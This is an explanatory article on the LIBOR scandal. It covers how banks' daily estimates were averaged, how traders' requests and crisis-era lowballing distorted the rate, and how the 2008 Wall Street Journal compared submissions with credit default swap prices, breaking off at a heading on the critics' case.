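# LIBOR manipulation: what happened when a benchmark rested on banks' unverified estimates

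## What was LIBOR, and how was it set each day?

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an interest rate published in London every business day to represent what large banks paid to borrow from one another without security. Each morning, every bank on a panel estimated the rate it would pay for a loan, and a data company dropped the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. Lenders, companies and derivatives traders around the world used the result in their contracts. In June 2012, British and American regulators fined Barclays for skewing its estimates, sometimes to help its own traders and sometimes to avoid bad press about its financial health. Cases against other banks followed.

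Hou and Skeie's *LIBOR* (2014), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traces the rate to 1969, when the banker Minos Zombanakis arranged an $80 million loan to the Shah of Iran and based the interest on the funding costs that a set of reference banks reported. By the mid-1980s the reporting banks were themselves borrowing heavily at rates that depended on their reports, which gave them a reason to report low. According to Hou and Skeie, this is why the British Bankers' Association (BBA), the trade association of banks operating in London, took control of the rate in 1986. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the discussion paper of an official inquiry led by the regulator Martin Wheatley, gives a more innocent origin, saying that the market for large shared loans and the new derivatives both needed a standard rate. Both accounts may be true, but if Hou and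 Skeie are right, the conflict of interest existed before the BBA published its first figure.

### What a benchmark does in a contract

A benchmark rate is a published figure that two parties agree to use so that they do not have to negotiate a new interest rate every few months. Banks that fund themselves with short-term loans like to lend at rates tied to a benchmark, because borrowers' payments then rise when the banks' own funding costs rise.

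Suppose a firm borrows $10 million for three months at three-month dollar LIBOR plus 20 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The $10 million is invented, but the other terms come from an illustration in the *Final Notice* (2012), the decision against Barclays by the Financial Services Authority, the British regulator. "Three-month" is the tenor, the length of the loan to which the rate refers. If LIBOR is 4.00%, the firm pays 4.20%. This is a yearly rate, because LIBOR was quoted that way by market convention, according to *ICE LIBOR Q&A* (2017), a guide from ICE Benchmark Administration, the company that later ran LIBOR. The firm therefore owes about $105,000 in interest for the three months, and each basis point change in LIBOR changes that amount by $250.

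In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum, which neither lends to the other. Suppose A pays B a fixed 4.00% on $1 billion, B pays A three-month LIBOR on the same amount, and they settle every quarter. If LIBOR is 4.10%, B owes $10.25 million and A owes $10 million, so B pays A the difference of $250,000. If LIBOR is 3.90%, A pays B $250,000. Each basis point change in LIBOR therefore shifts $25,000 a quarter from one party to the other.

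Nobody knows exactly the total value of the contracts that used LIBOR. The Wheatley discussion paper estimated at least $300 trillion: $165 to $230 trillion of interest rate swaps, about $30 trillion of exchange-traded futures and options, $25 to $30 trillion of forward rate agreements (contracts that fix the interest for one future period), some $10 trillion of syndicated loans and $3 trillion of floating-rate notes. The estimate assumes that half of all such contracts used LIBOR, and the paper warns that it is only indicative. Other published figures ran as high as $800 trillion. Business Standard reported that in mid-2008 the BBA's own website gave about $150 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBOR's Credibility* (2008) puts dollar swaps alone at more than $100 trillion in June 2007.

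These sums are mostly notional, so they don't measure the money at risk. A change in LIBOR of one basis point (0.01 percentage points), held for a year, would move $30 billion from one side of $300 trillion in contracts to the other, though a bank with positions in both directions would see much of its share cancel out. Households also had debts linked to LIBOR. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding the Libor Scandal* lists car, student and home loans, including over half of the flexible-rate mortgages in the United States.

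LIBOR was a family of rates. At the time of the scandal, the BBA published 150 of them a day, one for each combination of ten currencies and fifteen maturities from overnight to a year. Most of these rates mattered little. In the Wheatley paper's breakdown of swaps and floating-rate notes, three-month dollar LIBOR accounted for 53% and six-month yen LIBOR for 24%.

### A question about a loan that need not exist

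For every currency and tenor, the BBA asked each panel bank (a bank it had chosen to submit estimates) the same question. It wanted to know what interest rate the bank "could" get on a loan of "reasonable market size" if it requested offers from other banks shortly before 11 a.m. in London and took one up. The definition had taken this form since 1998.

The question was hypothetical, so a bank had to submit a rate for a seven-month loan in Danish kroner even if it had taken no such loan that morning or that year. A bank that had borrowed could properly submit a different rate from the one it had paid, because its loan might date from nine o'clock or be of an unusual size. Hou and Skeie point out that a bank claiming it could borrow $100 million for three months at 3.50% had no duty to back the claim with evidence.

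The survey asked for estimates because few banks need unsecured money in every currency and for every tenor on the same day, so a survey of actual loans would have left many of the 150 rates blank. Barclays sat on all ten currency panels and had to submit 150 estimates each morning. Overnight rates are easier to base on actual loans, because there is usually enough overnight lending to measure. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Box D* (2012), a short comparison of such rates, notes that central banks usually compile them as weighted averages of real transactions. Australia's rate came from 25 banks' daily reports of what they had borrowed and lent. Rates for longer loans usually came from a survey by an industry association.

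The BBA's definition of LIBOR was loose in places. It put no number on "reasonable market size", though Hou and Skeie cite one analyst's suggestion that the industry took it to mean a few hundred million dollars. Some people also confused the direction of the loan. *A review of the extent of awareness within the FSA of inappropriate LIBOR submissions* (2013), an internal audit that searched the Financial Services Authority's files for signs that staff had known of false estimates, mentions documents whose writers took LIBOR for the rate at which a bank should lend, rather than borrow.

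### From sixteen figures to one rate

The BBA chose the banks on each panel for their reputation, the scale of their business in London, their expertise in the currency and, to some extent, their credit standing. Each panel had at least eight members in the relevant years, and the dollar, sterling and yen panels had sixteen each. Only three of the banks on the dollar panel were based in the United States, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2008) told its clients, and the dollar rate came out before American markets opened.

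The daily routine was short. Each bank named one or more employees, the submitters, to answer for it. At Barclays they sat on the desk that managed the bank's own cash, which was a sensible place for them, since nobody in the building knew better what money cost. Between 11:00 and 11:10 London time they sent their figures, the submissions, to Thomson Reuters, the data company that acted as the BBA's agent. The rules told them to do this without reference to other banks' figures. Thomson Reuters looked for gross errors, ranked the submissions for each currency and tenor, threw out the highest quarter and the lowest quarter, and averaged what remained. It published the rates at about noon. Every bank's own submission came out each day too, under the bank's name, so that by lunchtime a rival or a journalist could see what each bank had said about its own cost of borrowing. (The BBA ended same-day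 publication in 2013.)

Statisticians call an average of this kind a trimmed mean. With sixteen submissions ranked from the lowest, $x_{(1)}$, to the highest, $x_{(16)}$, the four at each end drop out and the rate is the mean of the fifth to the twelfth:

$$\text{LIBOR} = \frac{x_{(5)} + x_{(6)} + \dots + x_{(12)}}{8}$$

Here is an invented morning for three-month dollars.

| Rank | Submissions (%) | Treatment |
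|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5.290, 5.300, 5.300, 5.305 | dropped |
| 5 to 12 | 5.310, 5.310, 5.315, 5.320, 5.320, 5.325, 5.330, 5.330 | averaged |
| 13 to 16 | 5.340, 5.350, 5.370, 5.450 | dropped |

The middle eight add up to 42.560, so their average, which is the day's rate, is 5.320%. A plain average of all sixteen would have been 5.329%, nearly a basis point higher, mostly because of the one bank at 5.450%. If that bank's submitter had typed 6.450 by mistake, the plain average would have risen by more than six basis points, while the trimmed mean would have stayed at 5.320%.

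The trimming coped well with a typing error or a single bank in trouble, but it did not correct an error that most of the panel shared. The formula also gave no extra weight to banks that had actually borrowed, so a bank that had taken out a billion dollars in new loans that morning counted the same as one that had guessed.

### What the submitter went on

In *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), the UK Supreme Court judgment on two former traders' appeals against their fraud convictions, Lord Leggatt observed that a submitter could not simply read the figure off a screen. In a busy market, prices changed from minute to minute, and lenders quoted different rates for different amounts. When the market was quiet, there might be no offers at all. The submitter then had to use the rate the bank had last paid to borrow cash, prices in connected markets such as commercial paper (short-term company debt)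 and derivatives, or brokers' predictions of that day's LIBOR. Using brokers' predictions was a little circular, because they were predicting an average of figures that their own predictions helped to shape.

The BBA knew that the market might make no offer for a given tenor. Under its July 2009 terms of reference, a bank then had to "use its market knowledge to supply an appropriate rate" that reflected its opinion of its own cost of funds as fairly and accurately as possible.

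Honest people could arrive at different estimates. If at 10:55 one lender offers a bank $200 million for three months at 5.31%, another offers $500 million at 5.33%, and a broker puts the market at about 5.32%, any figure from 5.31% to 5.33% is a fair answer. For a nine-month loan that nobody has quoted since last week, the fair range might be several times as wide. The Supreme Court considered such a range inherent in the exercise, and thought the procedure allowed for it by discarding the outliers and averaging the remaining estimates.

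On the swap above, two basis points of honest doubt are worth $50,000 a quarter. That doubt can also hide a false submission. An outsider who knew every offer the bank had received could catch a submission of 5.40%, but could not tell whether a submitter who gave 5.33% believed in that figure or merely found it convenient. The Financial Services Authority held that the definition left no room for considering anything unrelated to borrowing or lending between banks, including a trading position. Whether it is a lie to pick the convenient end of a fair range is a harder question, which the English courts spent ten years on.

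The ranges widened during the financial crisis. According to the regulator's auditors, from the second half of 2007 very few loans took place at some tenors, rates could vary with the size of the loan, and the gap between what strong and weak banks paid grew. They conclude that in those conditions LIBOR would have drifted away from other interest rates even if every submitter had been honest. Trading did not recover quickly. Hou and Skeie, drawing on the Wheatley review, report little or no trading in more than half of the fifteen tenors for the dollar, the most active of the ten currencies.

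### Who checked the figures

Thomson Reuters made the only routine check, comparing each submission with limits set by a BBA committee. The limits served mainly to catch mistakes and sudden large movements. The Wheatley paper gives a fair reason for not checking further, which is that manipulative changes are hard to define in advance. If a figure fell outside the limits, Thomson Reuters called the bank. If the call did not resolve the query, it went to the BBA's LIBOR manager and perhaps then to a subcommittee.

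The Foreign Exchange and Money Markets Committee chose the panels, designed the rate and oversaw the submissions. In 2008 it was a group of 15 market practitioners, according to Arnold & Porter. According to the 2012 Wheatley paper, its chair and both deputy chairs came from banks that submitted figures, and the BBA did not publish its members' names. The committee had little power over a bank that broke the rules. It could send written guidance, require another audit of the bank's submission process, or receive a recommendation to drop the bank from the panel at the next review, which by 2012 took place every two years. These powers did not include fines. Panel membership was voluntary, so a bank that resented the scrutiny could leave.

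The BBA never asked banks for proof of their estimates. Its instructions prescribed no method for arriving at a figure and no data to consult, and a bank did not have to base its submission on a loan even if it had just taken one. There was no standard procedure for checking submissions against records of actual transactions. The BBA was also poorly placed to demand such evidence, because it lobbied for the banks it was supposed to oversee. Many respondents to the inquiry's consultation raised this objection, according to its September 2012 final report, *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR*. Submitting to LIBOR and administering it were not specifically regulated activities under British law, so the Financial Services Authority could pursue a bank over its submissions only through the general principles of conduct that bound every firm it supervised.

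### EURIBOR and credit default swaps

European banking associations launched a similar benchmark, the Euro Interbank Offered Rate (EURIBOR), with the euro in 1999, and it became the main benchmark for contracts in that currency. Like LIBOR, it was a trimmed mean of banks' daily estimates, but it used a larger panel of 40 banks or more. The calculation excluded the highest and lowest 15% of estimates, leaving 28 to average from a panel of 40.

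A EURIBOR bank estimated the rate at which one "prime bank" was offering euro deposits to another at 11 a.m. Brussels time, rather than its own cost of borrowing, as in LIBOR. This let a weak bank submit a rate without revealing its weakness, which mattered on a panel whose 43 members had credit ratings ranging from AA down to CCC in 2012, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. But the rate was also harder to determine because the rules did not define a prime bank, and the Supreme Court thought EURIBOR arguably the more subjective of the two rates for that reason. This vagueness was avoidable. Australia's own benchmark was also based on a question about prime banks, but market participants there agreed each year on which banks those were.

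For LIBOR, each bank estimated its own borrowing rate, and outsiders had one independent gauge of how risky the bank looked, which was the price of a credit default swap (CDS) on its debt. A CDS is insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. At a price of 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of a bank's debt costs $100,000 a year. When investors grow more afraid that the bank will fail, the price rises, and the interest rate on unsecured loans to the bank should rise too.

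Hou and Skeie break LIBOR into five parts: the expected overnight rate for a riskless borrower, a premium for the length of the loan, the bank's credit risk, the lender's risk of having cash tied up when it is needed, and an allowance for uncertainty about all of these. A CDS price mainly reflects the credit risk, so it is a useful check on a bank's submission to the extent that fear of default is moving the rate and that the CDS and the loan run for similar lengths of time.

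## How could a false estimate move the rate, and who gained from it?

A panel bank had two possible reasons to submit a rate that its submitter did not believe. One of its derivatives traders might profit from a slightly higher or lower LIBOR that day and ask the submitter to help. Or its managers might order a lower submission, a practice known as lowballing, because they feared that a high one would make the bank look short of cash.

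Traders asked for higher or lower estimates depending on which contracts were about to settle, and they cared only about the published average. Lowballing always meant submitting an estimate that was too low, and it could go on for months. A bank that lowballed was concerned with its own figure, which was printed beside its name.

### A sixteenth of a basis point

Each floating payment on a swap depends on LIBOR on one particular day, so a false rate helped a trader on that payment only if it was published that day. The Financial Services Authority found that Barclays' traders knew every day how much they would gain or lose from a move of one basis point. Four Mondays a year were especially important, because most interest rate futures settle on the third Wednesday of March, June, September or December, at the rate published two days earlier.

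Traders wanted higher or lower rates depending on their contracts at the time. Deutsche Bank traders asked for a high six-month dollar rate in February 2005, a high three-month rate that November, and a low one-month rate in August 2007 and again in May 2008. These requests appear in *USA v. Connolly* (2022), the US Second Circuit appeals ruling that overturned two traders' fraud convictions. On one day in February 2007, a Barclays trader asked for a low one-month, a high three-month and a low six-month EURIBOR submission. The bank's submissions moved down one basis point, up two and down one, respectively, from the previous business day.

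The best-documented small example also comes from the American case. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed Michael Curtler, who was handling the bank's dollar submissions in London. Connolly's traders were due to receive one-month LIBOR on notional sums of about $15 billion, and he told Curtler they would prefer a higher rate. Curtler had expected to submit 4.29% but submitted 4.295%.

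That figure landed among the eight that counted, and the other seven were all 4.29%. The average was therefore

$$\frac{7 \times 4.29 + 4.295}{8} = 4.290625,$$

which Thomson Reuters published as 4.29063%. Without the favor it would have been 4.29%. Half a basis point on one submission had become a sixteenth of a basis point on the rate, or 0.000625 percentage points. For one month on $15 billion, that comes to

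$$\$15{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00000625 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx \$7{,}800.$$

This is a tiny sum for a large bank, but it took Connolly only one email, and he could send another the next time. Curtler testified that half a basis point was the typical adjustment. A desk with $15 billion resetting every business day that got the same result each time would make nearly $2 million a year.

Some positions were much larger. On Friday, March 10, 2006, a Barclays trader told a submitter that his desk had about $80 billion depending on the following Monday's three-month dollar LIBOR. That Monday was one of the year's four big futures dates. One basis point on $80 billion for three months is $2 million. On the Monday, the submitter told another trader that he would submit 4.90%, although he should be posting 4.91%. If his submission was included in the average, the one-basis-point difference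 lowered LIBOR by an eighth of a basis point, worth $250,000 on that position. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) mentions a larger exposure. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it stood to make or lose €68 million for each basis point of change in LIBOR or EURIBOR.

Connolly's $7,800 came from whoever owed Deutsche Bank one-month LIBOR that day, and those parties had no way of knowing about the email. The higher rate also applied to every other contract that reset on one-month dollar LIBOR that morning, so parties who had never dealt with Deutsche Bank gained or lost a little too.

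A request could hurt the trader's own colleagues. At least one Barclays trader used to shout across the desk to check that nobody wanted the rate moved the other way before he went to the submitters. At Deutsche Bank, the trader and the submitter were sometimes the same person. Curtler traded LIBOR derivatives himself and testified that he skewed submissions to suit his own positions.

### The most that one bank could do

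A single bank can move the rate even though the trimming drops extreme submissions. A discarded submission still occupies one of the four places at its end of the ranking, so it pushes another bank's figure into the average. Eisl and his co-authors call it a common misconception that trimming prevents a single bank from moving the rate.

In the previous section's invented example, the sixteen submissions ran from 5.290% to 5.450% and LIBOR came out at 5.320%. If the lowest bank submits 5.500% instead of 5.290%, Thomson Reuters discards that figure, but the rate still rises. The new submission pushes 5.340% out of the top four and into the eight figures that are averaged, while one of the 5.310% submissions moves into the bottom four and is discarded. The total of the eight rises by 0.030 percentage points, and LIBOR rises by an eighth of that, to 5.32375%.

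No bank acting alone could have raised the rate further that morning. A bank already in the top four changes nothing by going higher. A bank among the counted eight can at best take out its own figure, which is no lower than the fifth-ranked $x_{(5)}$, and let in the thirteenth-ranked $x_{(13)}$. A bank in the bottom four takes out $x_{(5)}$ itself and lets in $x_{(13)}$. The ranks here are those of the honest submissions, and the limit is

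$$\text{largest rise from one bank} = \frac{x_{(13)} - x_{(5)}}{8}.$$

On the invented morning, this limit is 0.375 basis points, whether the bank submits 5.5% or 55%. Similarly, the bank can lower the rate by at most $(x_{(12)} - x_{(4)})/8$, or about 0.31 basis points.

Some traders understood this well. In two of the Barclays requests from early 2006, they said they hoped the bank's figure would be "kicked out" of the average. Curtler could have submitted 5% in November 2005 and helped Connolly at least as much, because the figure that would have replaced his in the average was 4.295% or higher.

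Under the formula, one bank could move the rate further in periods when the banks' submissions differed more. When the submissions were close, the fifth and thirteenth figures were nearly the same, so one bank could hardly move the rate. Eisl and his co-authors measured this effect with the real three-month submissions from January 2005 to June 2012. For each day, they raised the lowest submission to the level of the highest and recalculated the rate, then did the same with the lowest two and the lowest three.

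| Banks acting together | Invented morning (basis points) | Dollar LIBOR, average | EURIBOR, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 0.54 |

These are estimates of what banks could have done, not of how often they did it. The averages also hide a large change over time. Three banks together could have moved dollar LIBOR by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15 afterwards, when the submissions had spread apart.

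Collusion relaxes the limit because each extra bank removes one more low figure from the counted eight and adds one more high one. The second bank exchanges $x_{(6)}$ for $x_{(14)}$, and the third exchanges $x_{(7)}$ for $x_{(15)}$. Figures tend to lie further apart near the ends of the ranking, so on the invented morning three banks had more than four times the effect of one. With up to four colluders, the other banks' honest figures still set a ceiling. A fifth colluder removes that ceiling because only the top four figures are discarded, so at least one false figure must be counted. The colluders can then push the rate as high as they dare, until the check for gross errors stops them. Regulators later documented traders seeking help at other banks, sometimes through brokers.

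Eisl and his co-authors calculate that using the median submission instead of the trimmed mean would have cut the effect of three colluding banks on dollar LIBOR from 1.50 to 1.14 basis points. The size of the panel mattered more. On the Australian dollar panel, which had only seven or eight members, three colluding banks could move the trimmed mean by 3.47 basis points, and the median was even easier to move.

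### Why a high submission became dangerous

Banks that lowballed their estimates did so mainly to avoid looking weak, not to move the average. Public interest in individual submissions grew from August 2007, when the money markets began to seize up. The submissions were published daily under each bank's name, so a bank that gave a higher figure than its rivals was in effect announcing that lenders trusted it less. Lenders might then charge it more or stop lending to it, so an honest submission could make a bank's funding problems worse.

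In late August 2007 the press reported that Barclays had borrowed twice in a fortnight from the Bank of England's emergency facility. On September 3 Bloomberg pointed out that the bank's three-month submissions in sterling, euros and dollars were the highest on each panel, and asked what was happening at Barclays. Senior managers worried about the publicity, and less senior managers told the submitters to lower the figures.

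On November 29, 2007, Barclays' submitter saw one-month dollar loans offered at 5.60% and intended to submit 5.50%, which would have been 20 basis points above the next highest bank. His superiors overruled him on a conference call because they expected bad press, and Barclays submitted 5.30%, the same rate as that bank.

This large cut probably had no direct effect on LIBOR that day. At 5.50% Barclays would have been the highest bank on the panel, and at 5.30% it was tied for highest. Either way, its submission was among the top four, which were excluded, so the average used the same eight submissions. The 20-basis-point cut would not have helped a trader who wanted a lower rate, but it gave the managers what they wanted because journalists looked at the individual submissions.

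### When every bank leans the same way

The rate was distorted because other banks had the same fear. Trimming offers no protection when every bank understates its estimate by the same amount. If all sixteen banks take ten basis points off their honest figures, the ranking does not change, the same banks are excluded, and the average falls by exactly ten basis points. In the invented example, LIBOR would have been 5.220% instead of 5.320%, a fall about thirty times as large as any one bank could have caused.

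Once most of the panel is understating its costs, the formula can even make matters worse by discarding an honest bank's figure as an outlier. Barclays' three-month dollar submissions were among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89% of the time between September 2007 and December 2008. This doesn't prove that its rivals were lying, because Barclays may have been a riskier borrower. But its submitters complained repeatedly that other banks' figures were too low.

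The banks did not need to conspire, because each could look at the previous day's submissions and avoid standing out. Until the rescue of the American bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, Barclays' submitters had only to avoid being the highest. Afterwards, a manager confirmed that they should set their figures in line with the other banks', and Barclays' twelve-month dollar submission fell by 46 basis points from one business day to the next. A submission chosen this way contains almost no information about the bank that sends it.

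Bonaldi, an economist, put both motives into a single model in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (2023). Let $s$ be the bank's true borrowing cost, $r$ its submission and $L$ the resulting LIBOR. The bank chooses $r$ to maximize the expected value of

$$\alpha L + v(L - r) - \gamma (s - r)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the bank's gain from a higher LIBOR, and is negative if its contracts favor a lower one. The term with $v$ is the benefit of looking safer than the average bank. The last term is the expected cost of a false figure, in lost credibility or penalties, and it grows with the square of the lie. Raising $r$ slightly raises $L$ by an eighth as much, and only if the submission is among the counted eight, which has probability $\varphi$. Balancing the gains against the cost gives the size of the understatement:

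$$s - r = \frac{1}{2\gamma}\left[v - \frac{(\alpha + v)\,\varphi}{8}\right].$$

The trading motive $\alpha$ has a weight of at most one eighth because a bank controls so little of the average, while the reputation motive $v$ keeps at least seven eighths of its weight because a bank fully controls its own submission.

Bonaldi then estimated the model from the banks' three-month dollar submissions and found that reputation explained most of the misreporting from September 2007 to the end of 2010. In the months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, LIBOR was on average at least 22 basis points too low. On the $1 billion swap in the previous section, that would save the party paying LIBOR $550,000 a quarter. On ordinary loans tied to LIBOR, borrowers likewise paid their lenders too little interest. Banks were on both sides of such contracts, so a bank that lowballed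 to protect its reputation could lose money on its own loans.

The 22 basis points is a minimum, and the true figure may well have been higher, because the method assumes that the bank with the weakest reputation motive had none. Until the end of 2008 that bank was Barclays, which the regulator caught lowballing. But the main estimate also assumes that all panel banks had the same average borrowing cost, which is hard to believe of late 2008. When Bonaldi dropped this assumption and used outside measures of borrowing costs, reputation still had a much larger effect than trading in those months, but the size of that effect ranged from about 15 to 93 basis points, depending on the measure. The ranking of the two motives in the crisis therefore looks much more certain than the size of the distortion.

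### What an outsider could see

Lowballing pushed LIBOR down for months, so it could leave a lasting gap between LIBOR and other market prices. Until August 2007, three-month dollar LIBOR mostly ran a few basis points above a comparable rate that brokers quoted for dollar deposits. It then fell below that rate, by about 200 basis points at the widest point after Lehman's failure. The change was visible in the two published series, but it did not prove dishonesty, because the two rates need not describe the same borrowers.

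A submission changed at a trader's request gave outsiders far less evidence of manipulation. On December 18, 2006, at a trader's request, Barclays lowered its three-month dollar submission by half a basis point for a single day. Eisl and his co-authors found that the highest and lowest dollar submissions were 12.4 basis points apart on average over the years they studied, and that banks constantly changed places in the ranking for ordinary reasons. They conclude that it is virtually impossible to prove a particular manipulation from submissions alone. An outsider would not even have known whether to look for a submission that was too high or too low, because, as the UK Supreme Court noted, that depended on the trader's positions on the day.

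Collusion might leave a clearer trace. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reports that unusually volatile rates can be a sign of it, and that the researchers hoped to build statistical tests on that basis. The published record shows almost no trace of requests within one bank. Bonaldi's estimate for September 2005 to September 2007 puts LIBOR 0.6 basis points too low on average, which is very weak evidence of manipulation. Yet in February 2006, Barclays' dollar traders sent their submitters requests on 16 of the 20 days on which the bank submitted rates.

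## What did the 2008 press analysis compare, and what did it find?

Lowballing could open a gap wide enough for outsiders to measure, and in spring 2008 the Wall Street Journal tried to measure it. Suspicions existed by September 2007, when the treasurer of one of London's largest banks told Gillian Tett of the Financial Times that LIBOR rates were "a bit of a fiction". The Columbia Journalism Review repeated the remark in its 2012 retrospective, *The Libor lie unravels*.

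In the Journal's first article, *Bankers Cast Doubt on Key Rate Amid Crisis* (April 16, 2008), Carrick Mollenkamp described bankers who suspected their rivals of hiding the high rates they paid for short-term loans. He wrote that no specific evidence of false reporting had emerged. He also gave an innocent explanation: many banks refused to lend to one another for more than a week, so their three-month figures were largely guesses.

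### The Citigroup note

That article's estimate of the error came from Scott Peng, an interest-rate strategist at Citigroup in New York. In an April 10 research note titled "Is LIBOR Broken?", Peng and two colleagues estimated that LIBOR was 20 to 30 basis points below banks' real borrowing costs. Investors who later sued the panel banks quoted his reasoning in their *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2012). He argued that banks had little incentive to post a realistic rate, let alone one that stood out, because nobody held them to the rates they posted.

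Peng compared LIBOR with several other rates. The Federal Reserve had recently auctioned $50 billion of one-month loans to banks at an average of 2.82%, about 10 basis points above one-month LIBOR. The borrowers had to pledge securities, which should have made these loans cheaper than unsecured ones. A bank that could really borrow at LIBOR had no obvious reason to bid more than that at the auction. But banks outside the sixteen-member panel could bid too, and some may have been financially weaker than the panel banks.

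He also used a Federal Reserve series for three-month Eurodollar deposits, which are dollar deposits held outside the United States. That May, analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pointed out that the series came from a broker's indicative quotes rather than from deals, and that the broker aimed for the upper end of what prime banks paid. That range is wide in a nervous market, so the series could be well above LIBOR even if every submitter were honest.

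The market commentator Simon Ward tried a similar check on the day of the Journal's article. In *Are banks suppressing LIBOR fixings?*, Ward (2008) reported that two brokers' dollar rates averaged 14 basis points above LIBOR, while their sterling rates were only 1 basis point higher. He doubted that banks were lying, because if they were, he would have expected them to understate both rates by about the same amount.

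### What moved on April 17

On the day the article appeared, the BBA said it had already begun its review of the banks' submissions, which it had planned for June. The next morning three-month dollar LIBOR rose from 2.7335% to 2.8175%, its largest one-day rise since August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds and set off alarm about banks everywhere.

No single bank could have caused this rise, because an average of eight figures rises by 8.4 basis points only if their total rises by 67. *Libor Surges After Scrutiny Does, Too* (Mollenkamp, 2008) gave some of the individual submissions. HSBC raised its submission by 12 basis points to 2.85%, and the British lender HBOS raised its by 10 to 2.86%, the highest on the panel. Bank of America moved from 2.75%, which was above Wednesday's LIBOR, to 2.77%, which was the lowest submission on Thursday. Every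 bank's Thursday submission was therefore higher than Wednesday's LIBOR.

The obvious reading is that the banks had been submitting low figures and became worried when the BBA started to look. A strategist at UBS told clients that the BBA was trying to bring posted rates back into line with the "shadow" market in which banks really borrowed. A spokesman for HBOS instead said that the bank had followed moves in American futures markets. If traders had begun to expect higher interest rates from the Federal Reserve, honest three-month dollar submissions would also have risen.

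Rates in other currencies do not show whether HBOS's explanation was right. Three-month sterling LIBOR fell by about 2 basis points that day and the euro rate rose by half a point, which would be expected either if HBOS was right or if banks had been hiding the cost of dollars in particular. Mollenkamp suggested that banks' heavy demand for dollar loans might have made the dollar rate more prone to inaccuracy, which would also be a reply to Ward's objection.

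The rises that followed make coincidence harder to believe. The New York Fed's analysts found that LIBOR rose 17 basis points over two days in April. In May, in a week when LIBOR's integrity was in the news again, the one-year dollar rate rose 21 basis points, and they judged from swap prices that a large part of this rise was unrelated to expectations of Federal Reserve policy. These rises don't prove that banks had lied earlier, because a submitter could have moved from the bottom of an honest range to the top once the BBA was watching.

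### From an insurance price to a borrowing cost

Mollenkamp and his colleague Mark Whitehouse published the newspaper's own analysis on May 29. For each bank on the dollar panel, they compared the three-month submissions with a borrowing cost that they inferred from the price of credit default swaps on the bank's debt. The financial blogger Felix Salmon attacked the analysis the same day. As Salmon, in *Defending Libor*, described the method, it treated LIBOR as a riskless interest rate plus a premium for the risk of default:

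$$\text{implied cost} = \text{riskless rate} + \text{CDS price}$$

$$\text{gap} = \text{implied cost} - \text{submission}$$

A lender that insures a loan in full has no default risk left, so after paying for the insurance it should earn about as much as it would on a riskless loan.

Citigroup had the widest gap, averaging 87 basis points. For example, if the riskless rate is 2.10% and insurance on Citigroup's debt costs 150 basis points a year, the implied borrowing cost is 3.60%, which is 0.87 percentage points above a submission of 2.73%. (The riskless rate and insurance price are invented to produce the right gap, and the submission is close to LIBOR in mid-April.) A lender who gave Citigroup $10 million for three months at 2.73% would receive $68,250 in interest and pay $37,500 for insurance, keeping $30,750. A riskless loan would have earned $52,500. No sensible lender would accept that,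 so either Citigroup could not really borrow at 2.73%, or the price of insurance exaggerated the risk of lending to it for three months. The Journal's evidence and its critics' objections concern which of these was true.

*Barclays the biggest Libor liar?*, a Fortune article (Gandel, 2012), gives averages for January 23 to April 16, 2008. Insurance prices and LIBOR had tended to move together until late January, when LIBOR drifted down as insurance became more expensive. The averages therefore measure the gap only during this divergence, not in calmer months.

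| Bank | Average gap (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Citigroup | 87 |
| WestLB | 70 |
| HBOS | 57 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 43 |
| UBS | 42 |
| Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Royal Bank of Scotland | about 30 each |

These figures come from the investors' complaint, and Gandel gives the same ones for Citigroup and Barclays. But CJR's *Opening Bell* (2008), a summary published the same day as the analysis, gives 83 for Citigroup. The analysis appeared seven weeks after Peng's note, and the result was awkward for him because his employer came out worst.

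For the published rate, the Journal found a gap of about 25 basis points before its April article and about 15 afterwards. It estimated that borrowers had saved $45 billion in interest on nearly $90 trillion of dollar loans and contracts in the first four months of 2008. That implies an average gap of 15 basis points over the four months, which is plausible because the gap opened only in late January.

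### Sixteen banks within six basis points

The newspaper had evidence besides the averages. On the afternoon of March 10, insurance prices implied that WestLB, a German bank hit hard by the crisis, was nearly twice as likely to default as Credit Suisse. The next morning the two banks submitted the same rate. Across the panel, three-month submissions stayed within 6 basis points of one another, while insurance prices varied far more. Darrell Duffie, a Stanford finance professor whom the reporters consulted, called the submissions "far too similar to be believed".

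Every bank faced the same riskless rate and submitted nearly the same figure, so the gaps in the table differ almost entirely because insurance prices differed. Citigroup's gap was 57 basis points wider than Barclays'. If submissions stayed within the range of 6 basis points throughout, insurance prices account for at least 51 of those. The table therefore roughly ranks the banks by how risky investors thought they were. It shows which banks understated their borrowing costs most only if the insurance market was right about each bank.

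The bunching also meant that an honest submission from Citigroup would have had little effect on LIBOR. If the bank's borrowing cost was really 3.60%, submitting that figure would have raised the average by at most three quarters of a basis point, but it would have been more than 80 basis points above every other bank's submission.

Duffie and two other academics, Mikhail Chernov of London Business School and David Juran of Columbia, reviewed the analysis before publication and considered its approach reasonable. Juran said it showed "very convincingly" that LIBOR was below what the market thought it should be. The analysis establishes that the two measures differed by more than chance would explain, but not that the banks were lying.

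The Journal wrote that its analysis "doesn't prove that banks are lying or manipulating" the rate, as Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported soon afterwards. The newspaper suggested two other possible causes. Banks had cut back on loans of three months or more, so submitters had to guess. American banks could also borrow more cheaply from the Federal Reserve, which reduced the demand for loans from other banks and might have held LIBOR down.

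### The critics' case

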